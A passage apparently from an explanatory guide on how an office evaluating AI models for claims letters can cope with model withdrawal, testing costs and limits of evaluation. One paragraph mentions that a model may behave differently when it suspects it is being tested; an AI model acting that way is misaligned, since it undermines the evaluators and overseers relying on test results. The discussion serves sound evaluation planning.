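Helen's second round depends on the March snapshot, which the supplier may have withdrawn by then. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it didn't promise that customers could keep running them. Helen can save the old model's letters and compare them with a newer model's letters for the same files, but they won't show how the old model would handle new files or different effort settings. A better safeguard is to include a model with downloadable weights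 in every round, since no supplier can withdraw it. She can also make a year's notice of any withdrawal a condition of the contract.

Most of the cost is caseworkers' time. At 20 minutes per comparison, 250 comparisons take about 83 hours, or a little over two working weeks for one person. That is little time for an office that handles 20,000 claims a year but a lot for a small charity, which would do better to use the results of a larger office that does similar work.

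A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Omar could also reply that the strongest models are not on sale. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which it doesn't plan to release. Helen can't test that model, but this doesn't matter if she only wants to choose a product. A minister planning for the next five years needs to know what such models can do, and has to rely on people with inside access.
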